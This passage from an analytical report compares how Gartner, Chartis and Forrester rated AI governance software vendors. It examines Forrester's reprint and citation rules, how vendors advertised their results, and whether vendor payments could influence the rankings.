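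One possible difference is security, which Gartner treats as one of the uses of AI governance software. Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* argues that governance and security are separate disciplines, with different owners, and that one product shouldn't try to do both. Credo AI has a commercial interest in that view, but the disagreement is real. A firm that counts protection against attacks as part of governance will mark down a product that leaves that to other software.

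Gartner's own results also vary with the buyer's purpose. Holistic AI was a Challenger in the Magic Quadrant, below the Leaders, but it ranked first for AI risk and compliance in Gartner's companion report, with 3.90 out of 5.

Chartis, a research firm that specialises in risk technology, assessed 28 suppliers in *AI Governance Solutions, 2025* (2026), according to Mitchell's *Chartis names SAS a leader in AI governance solutions* (2026). Chartis named the analytics company SAS a category leader, and Solytics Partners (2026), which sells software for managing model risk, announced the same result. Monitaur calls itself "the overall category leader", though Chartis named several category leaders.

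SAS's scores show how much an analyst firm's view of the market affects its ratings. Chartis rated SAS highest for model management (4.5 out of 5) and workflow (4.2), and gave it 4.0 for governance, one of six product criteria. Chartis traced SAS's strength to its long experience managing the risks of banks' models. By Forrester's account, that background should have been a handicap because it was outside AI governance.

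The four firms therefore agree on IBM more than on any other vendor. IBM's size and range may partly explain this, since a company with software for models, data, compliance and security can do well under almost any definition of the market. Credo AI's position depends more on the definition, and it does best where policy and compliance count most.

### No later Wave

Forrester does not appear to have published a Wave on responsible AI in the second half of 2026. Its latest report on the market is the unscored Landscape of April 2026. In 2025 the Wave came about four months after the Landscape, but more than seven months have passed since this year's Landscape. In *The Next Frontier Of AI-Led Transformation Calls For AI Governance*, Jakimowicz, Forrester's new senior analyst for the subject, lists autonomous systems, regulation and frontier AI as research topics and does not mention a Wave.

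The 2025 scores are still Forrester's most recent, and they describe products as they were in May 2025. Buyers who use them now need to ask each vendor what has changed, especially in its tools for overseeing AI agents.

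## How vendors advertised the results and what Forrester's rules allow

Forrester sells its reports to subscribers, but several vendors in the 2025 Wave, including Credo AI, IBM and Collibra, offer free copies of it on their websites. Forrester allows this by selling reprints, which are licences to distribute a report for a fixed period.

IBM offers the report on its website in return for business contact details. A compliance manager at an insurer, for example, can get a comparison of ten products without a subscription, and IBM gets the name of someone who is probably shopping for the kind of software it sells. Forrester receives a licence fee and gives licence holders data on how the reprint is used. Collibra tells readers who fill in the contact form on its blog post about the Wave that it may contact them about its products.

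According to Forrester's *The Dos and Don'ts of Reprints*, vendors should call the copy "complimentary" and may not put a price on it, such as "A $499 Value". They may not take any form of payment for access, but they may put the report behind a registration page, so Forrester evidently doesn't count contact details as payment. They have to distribute the whole report and take their page down when the licence ends. They may add an introduction, but not one that openly advertises their product, criticises a competitor or suggests that they sponsored the research.

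Vendors can't remove parts of the report, so someone who registers with Credo AI for a free copy also reads what Forrester thought of IBM and any criticism it had of Credo AI. But Forrester bars companies from distributing the full spreadsheet behind a Wave, so buyers with a free copy, unlike subscribers, can't adjust the weights to suit their own priorities.

### What vendors pay Forrester

In Forrester's *2024 Annual Report*, founder and chief executive George Colony says reprints make up 15% of contract value, the annual value of the firm's renewable research contracts. Total contract value was $311.9 million at the end of 2024, so reprints accounted for about $47 million. Forrester began selling reprint subscriptions that year, which let a customer use different reports during the contract. In 2025 its reprint revenue grew, while its research revenue as a whole fell by 7%.

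Besides buying reprints, vendors subscribe to Forrester's research and commission studies. Forrester has sales teams that deal only with North American technology vendors. But no single client accounted for more than 3% (about $12 million) of its 2025 revenue.

Forrester has also been trying to rely less on small vendors. Colony's letter says vendors with under $50 million in revenue had been "a meaningful portion" of Forrester's clients, but tended to sign up in good times and leave in bad ones. Forrester decided to concentrate on larger vendors and sell mainly to companies that use technology, such as banks.

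### The citation rules

Forrester allows only clients and reprint licence holders to quote its research, and it has to approve each public use in advance. A company that isn't a client may say that Forrester included it in a report, and may quote Forrester's blogs and press releases, but it may not advertise its scores.

A vendor that cites a Wave result must include a statement that Forrester endorses no company or product and that Forrester's opinions may change. The vendor may not put "Forrester" in the headline of a press release or compare itself with a named rival. It can say that it had the highest score on a particular criterion.

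Forrester also bans language and images that suggest an award, validation or endorsement, including pictures of trophies and laurels. A vendor must call itself "a Leader", not "Leader", and may not claim to be a Leader in a single criterion. It may not mention its position on the Wave graphic, for example by saying it placed in the top right.

Without a reprint licence, a client may make up to three statements based on a Wave. Forrester's examples are the client's overall result, its scores on up to three criteria, and one sentence from its profile. With a licence, the client can list every top score, quote more of the profile and display the Wave graphic. Forrester also supplies badges to licence holders that are Leaders, Strong Performers or Customer Favorites, but its rules list none for Contenders.

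Forrester doesn't score vendors in its Landscapes, so it lets them say that they were "named", "listed" or "included" in an "overview", but not that they were "ranked", "rated", "evaluated" or "featured". Vendors also can't call those in the report "the best" or "the leading" ones, or present information they supplied about themselves as Forrester's findings.

These are the rules as they stood in 2026, but most of the announcements date from 2025. Two older documents help show which rules applied then. One is a set of Wave guidelines from when Forrester still used four bands. The other is Forrester's *General Questions*, a list of answers for clients that still uses the name "Izola" for the firm's AI tool. Forrester dropped that name in early 2026.

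| Rule in 2026 | Did it apply in 2025? |
|---|---|
| Forrester approves public uses in advance | Almost certainly; it is in both older documents |
| No "Forrester" in press release headlines | Almost certainly; it is in both older documents |
| No comparison with named rivals | Almost certainly; it is in both older documents |
| Statement that Forrester endorses no one | Very likely; vendors printed a shorter version in 2025 |
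| No language of validation | Partly; the older guidelines allowed it as the vendor's opinion |
| Three statements without a reprint licence | Unconfirmed |
| Banned words for Landscapes | Unconfirmed |

### How the announcements compare with the rules

None of the three press releases about the Wave has "Forrester" in its headline. Credo AI refers to a "2025 AI Governance Solutions Report". Collibra uses "Independent Research Firm", the substitute that Forrester suggests. Monitaur calls itself a Customer Favorite in a "Groundbreaking AI Governance Market Assessment". "Groundbreaking" is Monitaur's own word, and the headline doesn't mention that Monitaur was a Strong Performer, though the release's first sentence does. Credo AI's blog post has the full name of the Wave in its title, but Forrester's headline rule covers press releases, not blogs.

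Credo AI's press release said the company believed the recognition "validates our belief" in practical AI governance, and Collibra also used "validates" in a similar statement about its vision. Forrester's 2026 rules ban the language of validation, but its older guidelines gave a sentence beginning "We believe" and containing "validates" as an example of what vendors could write. Forrester objected to vendors saying that Forrester had validated them. Credo AI and Collibra were following the pattern it had recommended, so it would be unfair to call this a breach.

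Credo AI's press release quotes eight sentences from the report and lists some of the company's 12 top scores. The 2026 rules allow far less for clients without a reprint licence, but Credo AI presumably had one, since it offers the report on its website. Forrester's example for licence holders is still only five sentences from the profile, though it isn't clear whether five is a limit or whether the same guidance applied in 2025.

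Collibra advertises two Forrester reports together on its sign-up page and says there that Forrester evaluated "more than 10" providers on "more than 19" criteria. The Wave on AI governance covered exactly 10 providers and 19 criteria, while the other report, on data governance, covered 13 and 28. The wording is true of the two reports together, but it could mislead someone who only wants the one on AI governance. Collibra gives the correct figures for each report in its press release.

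Announcements about the Landscape varied more. ModelOp reported its "inclusion" in an "overview of 22 vendors", wording that would satisfy even the 2026 rules. A year later, Airia used the approved terms "included" and "notable vendor" in announcing the 2026 report.

Superwise departed furthest from the rules. It put "Featured" and "Forrester" in the headline of its April 2025 press release. The ban on "featured" may not have existed yet, but the headline rule almost certainly did. The company also said it was joining "industry giants" IBM, DataRobot and Collibra. Its disclaimer closely matches the standard text that Gartner requires, with Forrester's name in place of Gartner's. Monitaur printed the Gartner text in a release of its own. The borrowed disclaimer suggests that Forrester's staff either didn't review Superwise's release or let a good deal pass. However, this copy of the release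 is on what looks like a test version of Superwise's website, so the company may have changed the text before sending it out.

The consulting firm Argano also promotes the Landscape. Argano's *The AI Governance Solutions Landscape, Q2 2025* says that the report "evaluates leading solutions" and covers "top vendors". The 2026 rules rightly forbid all of this wording, since a buyer who reads it could easily think that Forrester had tested 22 products and found them the best, when it had mainly collected information from the vendors and chosen those it considered notable.

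### How "a Leader" becomes "the leader"

Forrester insists on the word "a" in "a Leader," and the distinction is easy to miss. IBM and Credo AI were both Leaders, so neither could claim to have won. But the trade site TechIntelPro changed "a Leader" to "leads" when it ran its version of the press release under the headline *Credo AI Leads in 2025 AI Governance Solutions Report*.

Vendors also call themselves leaders right beside Forrester's words. Credo AI calls itself "the category-defining leader in AI governance". Monitaur calls itself "the leading AI governance solution for regulated enterprises" in the same sentence that reports its Strong Performer result. Collibra, also a Strong Performer in AI governance, calls itself "the leader in unified governance for data and AI". These are ordinary marketing claims, and Forrester's rules don't seem to prohibit them, but a hurried reader could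 mistake any of them for the result of the Wave.

Combining several firms' reports has a similar effect. In June 2025 Monitaur announced that "Various Market Analysts" had recognised it as a leading provider. These analysts included MarketsandMarkets, which had called Monitaur a leader, and Forrester, which had only listed it in the unscored Landscape. The headline is defensible as a summary of the group's reports, but not of Forrester's alone.

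Forrester left OneTrust out of the AI governance Wave, but the company advertises its AI-related scores from the later Wave on privacy software. OneTrust describes the privacy Wave as showing which products "support modern privacy and AI governance programs". The scores are real, and privacy software overlaps with AI governance, but a buyer who read OneTrust's page could wrongly believe that Forrester had compared OneTrust with Credo AI and IBM as AI governance software.

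### Only the top scores are public

Forrester scored ten vendors on 19 criteria each, for a total of 190 scores. Of the four vendors whose results are public, Credo AI has advertised 12 of its scores and Monitaur three, while the other two have advertised none. All 15 advertised scores are 5s, so a reader who judged the market from them alone would get too favorable a picture.

Forrester's rules keep almost all the unfavourable findings out of vendors' advertising. A vendor doesn't have to publish its own weak scores, and it may not publish a rival's. Credo AI, for example, can't point out that a competitor did badly on policy management. This restriction also prevents vendors from using Forrester's research to attack each other.

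A vendor may also not announce a result because it isn't a Forrester client. Holistic AI, for example, has announced no Wave result. If Forrester did score it and it wasn't a client, it could have said only that Forrester had included it, and couldn't have advertised its band or scores even if it had done well.

Forrester generally lets clients cite research for 18 months unless it has published something newer on the topic. Vendors could therefore advertise favourable results from the August 2025 Wave until about February 2027, when its findings on their products would be 21 months old.

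### Do vendors' payments influence the rankings?

Critics of industry analysts have long suspected that vendors who spend more get better rankings. The best-known lawsuits over this kind of complaint involve Gartner, not Forrester.

ZL Technologies, a small company that sold software for archiving email, sued Gartner in 2009 over a low placement in a Magic Quadrant. It argued that Gartner's method favoured large vendors with big sales and marketing budgets over those with better products. A federal court in California dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011. NetScout, which sells software for monitoring computer networks, sued in 2014 after Gartner rated it a Challenger rather than a Leader. It alleged that Gartner rewarded vendors who bought its services. Gartner won that case too, and Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2020.

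The courts in both cases treated the rankings as opinions, which American law protects. They did not find that the rankings were accurate or that money had no effect on them. The same reasoning would probably help Forrester if a vendor sued it, since the statement vendors must print also describes its ratings as opinions.

Academic research suggests that asking only whether vendors buy their rankings is too narrow. The sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who studied Gartner and other analyst firms at length, argue in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016) that analysts help create the markets they describe by naming a type of product and deciding which vendors belong to it. Vendors then have reason to build what the analysts are looking for. A company that can afford to talk to analysts regularly could gain from this even if no analyst ever changed a score for money.

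Forrester responds to the charge by saying that it keeps research and sales apart. It says that its methods are unbiased and open to the public, and its rules keep account managers out of the scoring. It also evaluates companies that don't pay it. In its older guidelines, Forrester invites "clients and non-clients alike" to take part in a Wave. Selling rankings could also hurt its business, because most of its contract value comes from research subscriptions, and banks and insurers would have little reason to renew theirs if they thought that the rankings were for sale.

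Public information about the AI governance Wave gives little support to the simplest form of the charge, that vendors get included and rated well because they pay Forrester. Monitaur has 20 to 50 employees, so it is unlikely to be one of Forrester's bigger customers, yet Forrester put it in the same band as Collibra, and it received better customer feedback than either Leader. OneTrust displays the graphic from the privacy Wave, and doing so normally requires a reprint licence, so it was probably paying Forrester by late 2025. Yet Forrester had left it out of the AI governance Wave a few months earlier.

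All four vendors with known results seem to be Forrester customers. Because only customers may advertise their results, this pattern would appear whether or not money affected the scores. For example, if Forrester scored ten vendors fairly, five of them customers, and named one customer and one non-customer as Leaders, the public would hear only about the customer.

A subtler risk is that reprint sales affect the format of the Wave. Vendors are more likely to buy reprints of results they want to advertise, so Forrester earns more when more vendors get such results. The 2024 changes, which removed the lowest band, arguably made that happen. Forrester had other reasons for these changes, and it named only two of the ten AI governance vendors as Leaders, the top band. But rules that keep salespeople away from individual scores don't address this incentive, because it applies to the design of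 every Wave.

A proper test of whether being a Forrester client affects a vendor's score would compare clients and non-clients across many Waves, allowing for differences in vendor size and product quality. It would also need to measure what each vendor spent before the evaluation, since a vendor that does well has more reason to become a customer afterwards. The spending figures are available to Forrester but not to outsiders.
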